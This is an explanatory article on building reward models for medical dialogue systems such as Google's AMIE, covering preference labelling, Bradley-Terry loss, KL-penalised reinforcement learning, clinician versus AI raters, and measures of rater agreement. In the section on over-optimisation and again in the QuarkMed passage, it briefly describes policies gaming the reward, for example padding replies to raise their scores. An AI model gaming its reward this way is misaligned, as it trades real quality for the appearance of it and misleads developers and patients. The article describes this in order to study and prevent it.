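# Training reward models for medical dialogue on physician and AI preferences

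## Background: preferences, reward models and reinforcement learning

A medical dialogue model is a large language model that talks with patients about their symptoms, test results or treatment. The leading example is Google's AMIE, a research system for diagnostic conversation. Developers usually start with a general-purpose language model, train it on medical conversations, and then adjust it by reinforcement learning, in which each of the model's outputs is given a number, the reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. In chess, the reward can be the result of the game, and in arithmetic, it can be based on whether the final answer is correct. A conversation with a patient has no such simple measure of success, so developers collect judgments about which of two replies is better and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgments. The judgments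 can come from clinicians, another language model, or both.

### Why medical dialogue has no answer key

Suppose a parent writes that her two-year-old has had a fever since last night. One good reply asks how high the fever is and whether the child is drinking. Another explains how to manage a fever at home and lists the warning signs. It might also be fine to mostly reassure the parent, or to send the family to a clinic the same day. The best reply depends partly on facts the parent has not mentioned and partly on how much risk a given doctor will tolerate.

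Even short factual answers are hard to grade automatically. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, note that correct answers to an open clinical question can differ in wording, order, terminology and level of detail, and that a single answer can mix true and false statements. Matching the text against a reference answer fails in such cases. Dialogue also requires choosing what kind of reply to give, and physicians often disagree about that choice. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 29,511 cases in which physicians, typically two per case, judged whether a model's reply met a written criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Disagreement was highest for criteria about seeking more context (30.0%) and about emergency referral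 (25.8%), which are similar to the choices involved in answering the parent.

Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater can often tell which of two answers is safer or more helpful without being able to write the best answer. However, a comparison carries little information. In Zhao's medical example, a rater prefers a cautious answer that admits uncertainty to a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. The label records only the choice, not how much the rater valued caution or whether the rater would still choose the cautious answer if it were three times as long.

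### The pipeline

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three basic stages: training a model that can follow a user's questions, collecting preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and optimising the first model against the reward model. For medical dialogue, it helps to split these stages into five steps.

1. Supervised fine-tuning. Developers train a language model to imitate good medical conversations. The result can already hold a plausible consultation.
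2. Sampling. Given a dialogue up to the patient's latest message, the model writes two different replies.
3. Labelling. A rater reads the dialogue and both replies and picks the better one. This judgment is a pairwise preference.
4. Reward modelling. Developers train a network to give the preferred reply a higher score than the rejected one.
5. Reinforcement learning. The dialogue model, which the literature calls the policy at this point, writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training shifts probability towards replies with high scores.

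*PrivMedChat* (Bhujel, 2026) applies this pipeline to conversations between patients and physicians, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and adding privacy protection at each training stage. In the middle stage, the physician's original answer always counts as the better reply, and a language model instructed to answer like a non-expert writes the worse one, so nobody compares the two. These default labels take almost no effort to produce, but they are accurate only if the physician's answer is actually better.

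### From preferences to a reward model

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of a dialogue and a reply into a single number. To train it, developers need a rule that connects two such numbers to a preference. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one reply depends only on the difference between the two rewards. For a dialogue x and replies A and B with rewards r(x, A) and r(x, B),

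P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference between two rewards into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 50%. The difference is called the margin.

Training lowers the average, over all labelled pairs, of the loss

loss = −ln σ(r(x, preferred reply) − r(x, rejected reply)).

Suppose the reward model scores reply A at 1.2 and reply B at 0.4. The margin is 0.8, so the model predicts a 69% probability that a rater will prefer A. If the rater prefers A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater prefers B, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. Training adjusts the margin in proportion to the probability the model assigned to the outcome that did not occur, so here the unexpected label has more than twice the effect of the expected one (0.69 against 0.31).

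The formula uses only differences between rewards. Zhao shows that adding any constant to the rewards of all replies to one dialogue leaves every predicted preference unchanged. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and a score of 1.2 does not mean that a reply is safe. If both replies in a pair are dangerous, the rater still picks one, and the reward model learns to score it higher than the other.

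The Bradley-Terry model also does not distinguish disagreement from indifference. If half of the clinicians prefer a reply that starts by asking the feverish child's parent questions and half prefer one that starts by giving her advice, the best-fitting margin between the replies is zero, just as it would be if every clinician found them equally good.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

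Training the policy to score as high as possible against a fixed reward model tends to go wrong. The reward model was trained on labels for only certain kinds of reply, so its scores for very different replies are extrapolations. A policy optimised strongly for these scores will produce replies that score well by accident, and past some point its reward keeps rising while its true quality falls, a failure known as reward over-optimisation.

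The standard protection is the KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the model that came out of supervised fine-tuning. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives to reply y in dialogue x, and π₀(y|x) for the probability under the starting model. Training then maximises the average, over dialogues and over the policy's own replies, of

r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ).

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets the size of the penalty on it. If a reply has become ten times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty reduces its reward by β × 2.3.

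This objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each reply by e^(r(x, y)/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the starting model gives equal probability to the two replies above, which have rewards of 1.2 and 0.4. The best policy then makes the higher-scoring reply 2.2 times as likely as the other when β = 1, and almost 3,000 times as likely when β = 0.1. A small β therefore turns a modest difference in reward into a near-certain preference for one reply, even if the reward model ranked the two wrongly.

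This solution can't be computed directly because that would require scoring every possible reply. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) approximates it by trial and error. In each round, the policy writes a batch of replies, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm raises the probability of words that led to better results than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. It stops moving a word's probability further once it has changed by more than a set fraction in that round, which keeps any one batch from changing the policy drastically.

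Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. It rearranges the exact solution to express the reward of a reply as β · ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) plus a constant that cancels within a pair. With this expression in the Bradley-Terry loss, developers can train the policy directly on the labelled pairs, without sampling replies or scoring them. DPO is simpler and needs less compute, though *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, a 2025 survey, reports that PPO with an explicit reward model can do better when developers tune it carefully. Lambert adds that the choice among DPO and its variants matters far less than the starting model and the data. For medical use, an explicit reward model also has the practical advantage that developers can test it against clinicians' judgments held out from its training before they train any policy on it.

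### Who supplies the preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses preferences supplied by people, while reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses preferences supplied by a language model. The AI company Anthropic introduced the term RLAIF in its work on Constitutional AI, where a model judged replies against written principles. The formulas above are the same for both methods. An AI rater receives the dialogue, the two replies and some instructions, and its choice replaces a person's in the training data.

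Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and an AI preference less than a cent. The human figures are for general raters, and physicians' time is more expensive and scarce. To build their set of 3,800 exam-style questions, Philipp and colleagues assigned 1,000 questions, with five answers per question, to each of nine physicians, and a tenth physician settled disagreements. Each of the study's nine AI raters evaluated all 3,800 questions.

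Lambert's rule of thumb for quality is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Noise means errors in no particular direction. If reply A is clearly better and clinicians mislabel the pair one time in five, at random, then with enough labels the fitted probability for A settles at 80% and the margin at about 1.4. That margin is too small, but it still favours A, and more labels make the estimate more precise. Bias means repeating the same mistake whenever the same situation arises. An AI rater may favour a certain kind of text, for example, as did four of the five that Philipp and colleagues tested on their own answers. More labels from such a rater make the reward model learn the mistake more precisely.

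The rule is only approximate, because clinicians also share habits, and some of their disagreement reflects real differences of view that averaging cannot turn into a single right answer. Still, it explains why developers want both AI raters to supply many ratings and clinicians to correct errors that more ratings would not remove.

### Measuring agreement between raters

Any claim that clinicians disagree, or that an AI rater can stand in for them, depends on a measure of agreement. Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It flatters raters who mostly use one label, because they would often coincide even if neither had looked at the items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

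κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. A widely used scale calls values from 0.21 to 0.40 fair, from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, and from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial.

Suppose two physicians each compare the same 100 pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair from model A and one from model B. They agree on 80 pairs and disagree on 20, and each physician prefers model A in ten of those 20. Kappa then depends on how many of the 80 agreements favor each model.

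| Both prefer A | Both prefer B | Split | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 70 | 10 | 20 | 80% | 68% | 0.38 |
| 80 | 0 | 20 | 80% | 82% | −0.11 |

In the middle row, each physician chooses A 80 times out of 100. By chance, they would both choose A in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and both choose B in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement is 68%. Observed agreement is 80%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.38.

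The same effect appears in real data. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models sort grading criteria into types. The models agreed 80% of the time, but chance agreement was 65%, so Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was about 0.43. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared simulated patients and favoured one simulator so heavily that kappa fell to −0.06 despite substantial raw agreement. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the distortion becomes evident once the more common label applies to over about 60% of items.

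For pairwise preferences, kappa also depends on how the analyst labels the replies, even when the judgments are the same. If the screen shows the two replies in random order and the analyst records "left" or "right" instead of "model A" or "model B", each label turns up about half the time, chance agreement drops to 50%, and all three rows of the table give a kappa near 0.60. Coding by model measures whether the physicians agree on which pairs are exceptions to the usual winner. Coding by position is more relevant to a reward model because it measures agreement on the better reply, which is what the model trains on.

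In a study by Philipp and colleagues, ten physicians marked individual answers as correct or incorrect. Their raw agreement averaged 84.1% and their kappa averaged 0.612. The gap between the two measures was widest for the two weakest models, whose answers the physicians accepted only 13.6% and 16.6% of the time. Agreement can be much lower when clinicians compare replies on a single quality. In *MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a set of open clinical language models, clinicians judging which of two replies was safer reached a kappa of only 0.306. An AI rater's kappa with the clinicians on the same question was 0.311. The AI rater therefore agreed with the clinicians about as much as they agreed with one another, so its low kappa alone is not a reason to reject it. Without the raw agreement, a kappa this low could reflect either real disagreement about safety or the dominance of one label.

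## How published medical systems built their preference data

The first medical dialogue models to go through the whole pipeline appeared in 2023, and each used preferences from one kind of rater. Developers later mixed clinicians' labels with AI labels. Google's AMIE has the fullest published account of such a mixture.

### Single raters in 2023

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had six medical postgraduates and physicians rank 20,000 outputs from Zhongjing, a Chinese model with 13 billion parameters. Half of the material came from the model's training set and half from elsewhere, so that the reward model would also see unfamiliar cases. Zhongjing wrote four replies to each question, and the annotators ranked them independently. When two annotators disagreed on the order, a third expert decided.

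A ranking of four replies contains six pairwise preferences, because the top reply is preferred to three others, the second to two and the third to one. If the 20,000 outputs are single replies, they make up 5,000 rankings and 30,000 preferences. An annotator therefore produces six labels for each question they read, but the labels are not independent, since an annotator who misreads the question may get several wrong at once.

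The annotators followed nine criteria in a fixed order of priority, from accuracy, safety and ethics at the top to a warm tone at the bottom, so a curt reply with the right dose should rank above a friendly one with the wrong dose. When all four replies to a question contained false information, Yang and colleagues replaced them by hand with an admission that the model did not know.

Yang and colleagues then trained the policy with PPO and compared it with a version trained without reinforcement learning. The gains were largest in safety, which human experts judged, and in the length of replies. Professionalism and fluency, which GPT-4 judged, improved less. Yang and colleagues treat length as a sign of how much information a reply contains. Longer replies could equally reflect length bias in the annotators or the reward model, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations.

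HuatuoGPT, a Chinese model with seven billion parameters, relied on an AI rater for its preference data. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *HuatuoGPT, towards Taming Language Model to Be a Doctor*, sampled several replies to each patient message and had ChatGPT score them for informativeness, coherence, fit with human preferences and factual accuracy. No clinician compared replies for the reward model, but ChatGPT's instructions included the diagnosis a real doctor had given in the same case, so some clinical judgment influenced the labels.

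A reference diagnosis helps with only some errors. If the doctor diagnosed gastroenteritis and a reply suggests appendicitis, the rater can detect the conflict. But if one reply asks where the pain is and another lists five home remedies, the diagnosis does not settle which is better, so the choice depends on ChatGPT's own tendencies. Zhang and colleagues had criticised ChatGPT for never asking patients questions, yet they report that the model trained on its scores asked follow-up questions and a version without reinforcement learning did not. They give no counts. Yang and colleagues print one case, in which HuatuoGPT offered a patient with a peeling rash a diagnosis and a drug without asking anything. This is also weak evidence, because it is a single example chosen by the developers of a competing model.

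Physicians who compared anonymised replies preferred HuatuoGPT to ChatGPT for 52% of 100 single questions and 58% of 50 longer consultations. With samples this small, neither figure is distinguishable from an even split. HuatuoGPT won only 10.5% of the single questions against GPT-4. These results also do not isolate the effect of the reward stage, because Zhang and colleagues had also fine-tuned the model on about 96,000 questions and conversations from real doctors.

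It is unclear whether people or an AI model rated the replies for a third system, IvyGPT. In *IvyGPT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe their method as reinforcement learning from human feedback and write that people scored the replies, but their next sentence says a "scoring LLM" assigned the scores. The passage matches HuatuoGPT's description almost word for word, and they do not report how many preferences they collected. IvyGPT therefore can't serve as evidence for either kind of rater. The paper also presents the model's long replies, which average 271 words, as a merit.

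### AMIE's six preference datasets

*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025), published by Google in March 2025, describes a version of AMIE that follows a patient's treatment over several visits. It consists of two language-model agents. The Dialogue Agent chats with the patient, and the Mx (management) Agent reads clinical guidelines and writes the treatment plan.

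The developers applied preference training to the Dialogue Agent, which runs on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small and fast Google model. They first used supervised fine-tuning to train the agent on real and simulated consultations, medical questions and record summaries. They then trained a reward model, also based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, on six sets of preference pairs. In the table, MedQA is a set of medical exam questions, and Med-PaLM 2 is an earlier medical model from Google.

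| Dataset | Pairs | Where the two responses came from | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-visit dialogue | 470 | AMIE; Gemini 1.5 Pro | Clinicians' comparison |
| Cardiology case management | 1,473 | AMIE, restyled; human expert | Default: expert wins |
| Breast cancer case management | 100 | AMIE; human expert | Default: expert wins |
| Single-visit dialogue | 2,184 | AMIE or Gemini 1.5 Pro; Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
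| MedQA answer explanations | 191 | Med-PaLM 2 for both | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Health record summaries | 65 | Med-PaLM 2 for both | Gemini 1.5 Pro |

Palepu and colleagues list the rater of the first three sets as human, which gives 2,043 human preferences and 2,440 AI preferences. But 1,573 of the human preferences are default labels, so clinicians compared two replies in only 470 of the 4,483 pairs (10.5%). Default labels account for 35% of the pairs and AI labels for 54%.

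The default labels still required clinical work, since an expert had to write each winning answer, which probably takes longer than choosing between two finished ones. But the labels don't include a judgment of AMIE's answer.

Clinicians compared about one pair of dialogues per condition across 464 common conditions. The AI rater, Gemini, compared an average of two pairs per condition across the same 464 conditions and another 628 uncommon ones. For dialogues about uncommon diseases, the reward model therefore learned only from Gemini's preferences, with no clinician comparisons to counter any misjudgments.

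The paper gives no agreement figure for clinicians and Gemini on the same pairs, so it is hard to tell how often Gemini misjudged. Readers can't calculate one from the two dialogue sets either, because the two sets' replies came from different combinations of models. In some pairs, Gemini 1.5 Pro rated a reply it had written itself, so it may have favored that reply.

Clinicians chose between replies, while Gemini scored each reply from 1 to 7. Palepu and colleagues do not explain how they turned two scores into a preference or what they did with ties. If they recorded only which reply scored higher, a pair scored 7 and 2 counted the same as a pair scored 5 and 4.

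### Why AMIE's cardiology answers needed restyling

In the cardiology set, the expert's answer is labelled as the preferred one in all 1,473 pairs. Any feature that reliably separates the experts' answers from AMIE's will therefore predict the label, even if it has nothing to do with cardiology. Palepu and colleagues note that the experts wrote shorter and more specific answers. A reward model could have learned to score answers on that style and not on their medical content.

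Suppose expert answers run to 100 words and AMIE's to 400, and the reward model subtracts one point per 100 words. The expert's answer then scores 3 points higher. Just by counting words, the model predicts the correct label with 95% confidence, and its loss is 0.05, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives every answer the same reward. During reinforcement learning, the same reward would favour short messages to patients, including those that leave out a useful question or a warning.

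To remove this shortcut, the developers used AMIE answers in the same style as the experts'. With style held roughly equal, the reward model should rely more on differences in clinical content. However, restyled text can keep traces of its origin, such as recurring phrases, and Palepu and colleagues report no test of whether a classifier could still tell the answers apart. Specificity is also partly a matter of substance, since naming a drug and dose is more useful than saying "start a beta blocker". Adding such missing detail to AMIE's answer hides a real weakness, but leaving it out preserves some of the difference in style.

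The paper mentions restyling only for cardiology. The 100 breast cancer pairs may contain the same shortcut, although they are just 2% of the data.

### What the policy practised on

For reinforcement learning, Palepu and colleagues used 13,104 dialogue prompts and 191 MedQA prompts. Each dialogue prompt contained a short case description and a consultation up to the patient's latest message, and the policy had to write the doctor's next reply. Each MedQA prompt contained a question and its answer, and the policy had to explain the reasoning. They used the same algorithm as for Gemini 1.5, and their description gives no value for the KL penalty.

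The dialogue prompts covered all 1,092 conditions, with an average of 12 prompts per condition. They made up 98.6% of all prompts, so in this stage the policy trained almost entirely on dialogue, the task that matters most for a chatbot. Clinicians labelled 470 of the 2,654 dialogue preference pairs (18%).

Cardiology plans, breast cancer plans and record summaries account for 1,638 preference pairs, 37% of the reward model's training data, but no prompt asked for any of them, so those pairs could influence the policy only indirectly. For instance, if the reward model learned from the cardiology set that good plans name a specific drug, it might also reward a chat message that names one. It is an open question whether such lessons carry over from written case plans to conversation, and Palepu and colleagues do not test it.

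All the dialogue prompts also came from single visits. The policy had seen multi-visit conversations during supervised fine-tuning, but the reward stage did not train it on follow-up visits, such as asking at a second visit whether the tablets from the first had helped.

### The consultation study

Palepu and colleagues compared the finished AMIE system with 21 primary care physicians, using 21 patient actors in India and Canada. Each of the 100 scenarios followed a fictional patient through three visits by text chat. The same actor played each scenario twice, once with AMIE and once with a physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. Both AMIE and the physicians could consult 627 clinical guidelines. Ten specialist physicians, also blinded, rated the transcripts and the plans.

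At the first visit, the specialists judged 88% of AMIE's plans appropriate overall, against 74% of the physicians' plans. The difference was no longer significant at later visits. AMIE kept its lead in precision at all three visits, with sufficiently precise treatment recommendations in 94%, 90% and 91% of cases, compared with 67%, 70% and 70% for the physicians. Actors and specialists also rated ten aspects of management reasoning, such as monitoring and shared decisions. Typically, AMIE scored higher in 42% of comparisons and the physicians in 8%, while the rest were ties or lacked a rating.

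These are good results for AMIE as a whole, but they cannot show what the hybrid reward contributed. The study compared the complete system with physicians and did not test a version without the reward stage, or one trained on only clinicians' or only AI preferences. Comparing the results with the earlier AMIE's would not isolate the reward's effect either, because the developers replaced the underlying model, PaLM 2, with Gemini 1.5 Flash and added multi-visit training dialogues, a memory that persists between visits, the Mx Agent and reinforcement learning.

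The paper describes no preference training for the Mx Agent, which retrieves guidelines, drafts four plans and merges them into one. The study's main findings, on plan quality and use of guidelines, therefore depend heavily on an agent that the reward did not train. Ratings of the conversation are closer to what the reward was meant to improve. But the Dialogue Agent also plans each reply, drafts it and revises the draft against a list of criteria, and these steps could produce much of the same benefit.

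The paper's ablation, a test in which developers remove parts of a system to see what each one adds, covers only the Mx Agent. On 20 separate scenarios, guideline retrieval, structured reasoning and drafting each improved the plans. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the plans and preferred the generated ones to human-written ones in 75% to 95% of comparisons. Nobody ran an equivalent test on the reward stage, which would require comparing four versions of the Dialogue Agent (supervised fine-tuning alone, then with clinicians' preferences, AI preferences or both) on the same patients with the same prompts.

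### Later AMIE systems and other hybrids

*Nature* published the disease-management study on 17 June 2026, as Schaekermann (2026) announced in *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health*. Two months later, Google presented an AMIE with a different design in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026). It combines three agents based on Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One talks with the patient, one plans and one watches the video. The developers coordinate the agents through prompting and describe no preference training of their own, but they mention reinforcement learning with simulated patients as a possible next step.

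Without a separate medical reward stage, this system listed the correct diagnosis first in 91% of cases across 100 new scenarios with patient actors, against 77% for ten primary care physicians. It also earned 83% of the points on case-specific checklists, against 68% for the physicians. The stage may still have been useful in 2025, because Gemini 1.5 Flash is a much weaker starting point than Gemini 3, but these results make it harder to assume that repeating AMIE's mixture would help.

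AMIE's other recent studies do not fill the gap. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) compares primary care physicians with a version of AMIE that can interpret images, and its analysis of where AMIE's advantage comes from concerns the use of images. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, 2026) reports on AMIE taking histories from real patients before urgent care appointments. That study had a single arm and no second version of AMIE for comparison, so it could not isolate the effect of any part of the training.

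Outside Google, the closest relative of AMIE's mixture is QuarkMed, a medical model from Alibaba that serves millions of users. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report*, divide the labelling by the quality they want to measure. For helpfulness, which they consider easy to judge, human annotators compare replies to tens of thousands of real user prompts. For honesty, by which they mean medical accuracy, checking every claim by hand would cost too much, so people and AI share the work in a loop:

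1. People correct a set of scored examples, and the developers train an AI rater on them.
2. The AI rater scores several replies to each prompt, which yields preference pairs.
3. The developers filter these pairs, add manually annotated ones and train a single Bradley-Terry reward model on both.
4. The reward model scores new replies, and cases with wrong or ambiguous scores go back to human annotators.

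AMIE's preference data, as published, form a fixed collection, whereas QuarkMed's annotators keep correcting the reward model where it fails. For helpfulness, they also label new replies that the policy writes during reinforcement learning, which lets them catch tricks such as padding a reply to raise its score. Li and colleagues do not report how many labels came from people and how many from AI, or how many annotators were clinicians. They compare two methods of optimising the policy but not different mixtures of labels, so their results do not show the value of mixing human and AI labels either.

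Other recent systems leave the reward to AI. In *Doctor-R1* (2025), a copy of the open model Qwen3-8B scores each turn of a consultation on five weighted dimensions, and another copy plays the patient. *PulseMind* (2026) uses an AI model to compare the policy's replies with those of five other models. Clinicians only audited this process. Fifty medical experts looked at a random 10% of the AI judgments and recorded whether they agreed. Their answers served to validate the scoring method and were not used as preferences for training.

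## Collecting preferences from clinicians and what they measure

Clinicians compared the two replies in only about a tenth of AMIE's preference pairs. Developers treat clinicians' comparisons as the standard that cheaper labels should match. A clinician's choice depends on the quality of the replies, but also on the clinician's training and taste, the information on the screen and the answers the form allows.

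### Choosing the clinicians

Senior and junior doctors can prefer different replies. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues, 2025), three residents, three fellows and three consultants assessed answers to 100 written eye cases. For each case, one rater of each grade compared AMIE's answer with the answer from the ophthalmologist who wrote the case, without knowing which was which. Consultants preferred AMIE's answer in 36% of pairs, fellows in 55% and residents in 67%. Sevgi and colleagues suggest that residents liked AMIE's thoroughness, while consultants wanted a more focused answer.

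A reward model would learn a different preference from each group. If it assigned a single margin to AMIE's answers over the human ones, that margin would be −0.58 when trained on the consultants' votes and +0.71 when trained on the residents'. Training on all the votes, 52.7% of which favored AMIE, would give +0.11, which is close to indifference and describes neither group. With three raters per grade, however, one or two raters with strong preferences could account for much of the gap.

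The evidence on region and years in practice is thinner. *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions* (Brooks, Blankson and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 52 physicians, who each ranked three anonymous replies to each of three patient questions from the Reddit forum r/AskDocs. A verified physician wrote one reply, GPT-4 another and Meta AI the third. GPT-4 had the best average rank (1.63, where 1 is best), followed by Meta AI (1.83) and the physicians (2.53).

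GPT-4's average rank was 1.55 in North America, 1.59 in Africa and 1.91 in Asia. Meta AI did slightly better than GPT-4 in Europe and in the Americas outside North America, but each of those regions had only one respondent. Physicians with less than five years in practice gave GPT-4 an average rank of 1.58, and those with 10 to 15 years gave it 1.56. The physician's reply came last in every region and at every level of experience.

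Brooks and colleagues ran no statistical tests on these subgroups. The gap between Asia, with eight respondents, and North America, with 25, is about two standard errors if every ranking is treated as independent, but three rankings by the same person are not independent. The survey therefore gives some evidence of a shared preference and very little evidence of regional differences. General forum questions may also fail to reveal the differences that matter most in practice, such as which drugs are available. The ophthalmologists in Sevgi and colleagues' study, who worked in three countries, asked for drug names specific to their own countries.

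Borgohain and Mariathas found that the identity of the physician explained only 2.4% of the variation in whether a reply met a written criterion, so physicians differed little in general strictness. When they removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, disagreement fell by just 0.06 percentage points. But their measure captures whether a physician passes more replies overall, not whether that physician likes short ones, so it doesn't contradict the split among ophthalmologists. Developers who record each rater's grade, specialty and country can at least look for such splits before averaging hides them.

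### What the clinicians see

For AMIE's dialogue comparisons, Palepu and colleagues showed clinicians a case vignette, the dialogue up to the patient's last message and two possible replies. The vignette helps clinicians judge whether a reply is heading in the right direction, but it can also introduce hindsight. If it reveals that the patient has appendicitis, a guess of appendicitis after one message may look better than a question about where the pain is, even though the question is the sounder step for a doctor who does not yet know the diagnosis.

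Too little information can instead make physicians disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement between physicians by 2.55, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. But these gaps explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so filling them would settle few disputes. One compromise would be to show clinicians only the information the policy has at that point, then reveal the rest of the case after they vote.

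Clinicians should also not know who wrote each reply. Removing names may not be enough. In the ophthalmology study, AMIE usually answered in structured lists that no colleague would write, so Sevgi and colleagues had it turn them into prose and leave out anything that identified the author as an AI.

A vote can cover one reply or a whole conversation. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where clinicians put their own questions to two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They can continue the conversation before voting, and did in about 20% of cases. In those cases, it is unclear which reply decided the vote. AMIE's format gives a reward model a clearer label for each reply, but the clinician has to judge a question to the patient before seeing the patient's answer.

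Long replies are also hard to compare. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested an interface that splits both replies into single claims, fades the less relevant ones and links claims that match. Among 160 members of the public, agreement with the reference labels rose from 61.6% to 66.3%, and each comparison took 18 seconds longer on average. The gain was larger among people who were less sure of their choices. The study excluded questions that required specialist knowledge, so the result may not hold for clinicians. Shi and colleagues also consider the interface poorly suited to judging tone or coherence, both of which matter when a doctor gives bad news.

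### Ties and separate criteria

Ties are common when two replies are similar. In *Towards Democratization of Subspeciality Medical Expertise* (2024), specialists compared AMIE's answers on heart cases with those of general cardiologists and called 17.7% of the pairs a tie on management. When they compared cardiologists' answers written with and without AMIE's help, the share of ties rose to 42.7%.

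Much of the disagreement between physicians is also about whether a difference is worth recording. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), eight physicians marked whether clinical decisions promoted a given value, violated it or were neutral. Pairs of physicians agreed 59% of the time. In 83% of the disagreements, one physician chose "neutral" and the other did not, and in the rest they took opposite sides.

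A form without a tie option forces clinicians to choose even when they consider two replies equally good. If they choose at random, the votes cancel out and the fitted margin stays near zero. But small differences can decide the vote, as in one comment on MedArena: "Essentially a tie, but clearer formatting." In the training data, such a forced vote counts as much as a vote against a reply with a dangerous dose. Many such votes would teach a reward model to favour formatting.

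The standard Bradley-Terry loss has no place for ties, but developers can count a tie as half a vote for each reply. With margin m, the loss for that pair is then

loss = −½ ln σ(m) − ½ ln σ(−m),

which is lowest at m = 0. The reward model learns that the two replies are equally good. MedArena also lets clinicians reject both replies. That answer can't enter a pairwise loss either, but it identifies pairs in which the better reply may still be unsafe.

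A vote alone doesn't show why a clinician preferred a response, and only 153 of the 1,571 votes on MedArena came with a reason. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. For questions about communicating with patients, 60% concerned clarity and presentation, which suggests that what clinicians value depends on the task.

Scoring separate criteria gives more detail but can miss faults that the criteria don't cover. After voting, Sevgi and colleagues' raters scored both answers on five criteria, and AMIE did clearly better on all of them. They judged its choice of investigations appropriate in 88.7% of cases, against 56.0% for the human answers. Yet AMIE received only 52.7% of the overall votes. The form had an item for whether the investigations were comprehensive but none for unnecessary tests, although raters complained about excessive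 tests and treatments in their comments. They could take that fault into account in their overall vote. Asking for a vote first and scores afterwards makes such gaps in the criteria visible.

### How many clinicians per pair

Physicians agree imperfectly even on whether an answer is correct, with an average kappa of 0.61 in the German study by Philipp and colleagues. Having more raters per pair helps if their errors are independent. If each clinician picks the better reply 80% of the time, a majority of three picks it 90% of the time. On a close pair, where each clinician picks it only 55% of the time, the majority picks it 57% of the time.

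A budget of 3,000 votes could cover 3,000 pairs once or 1,000 pairs three times. For training, covering more pairs is often more useful, because the reward model can average out errors across similar pairs. A test set needs several votes per pair, because a wrong label there counts a correct prediction as an error. Developers can also collect fewer votes by asking a third clinician only when the first two disagree, as Zhongjing's developers did. They should keep the individual votes, because a majority label hides the difference between a unanimous decision and a 2–1 split, which on its own implies a margin of 0.69.

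### Do clinicians vote for the safer reply?

The largest study of this question, *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), uses data from MOOVE, an online platform where clinicians assess language models' answers to medical questions. It analyses 26,804 blinded comparisons in which more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries judged replies from 13 models. The clinicians also scored replies on several criteria, using a scale of −2 (dangerous or seriously misleading), −1 (notable problems), 0 (mixed), +1 (good with minor issues) and +2 (strong). Elhassan and colleagues count −1 and −2 as failures.

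They conclude that clinicians' preferences are a poor proxy for safety. Their first argument compares whole models. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, while the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed in only 7.2%. For the twelve models in their main table, the rank correlation between preference and failure rate works out at about 0.06, which is practically none. (One of their figures gives −0.64, which the table does not reproduce.)

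However, the models did not all answer the same questions. Clinicians in each specialty chose which models to test, and models that accept images received more of the difficult image cases. Replies about electrocardiograms failed on harmlessness or accuracy 89.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for endocrinology. A model's failure rate therefore depends on which questions it received, while each vote compares two replies to the same question. A model given many hard cases can fail often and still win most of its comparisons, even if no clinician ever prefers the more dangerous reply.

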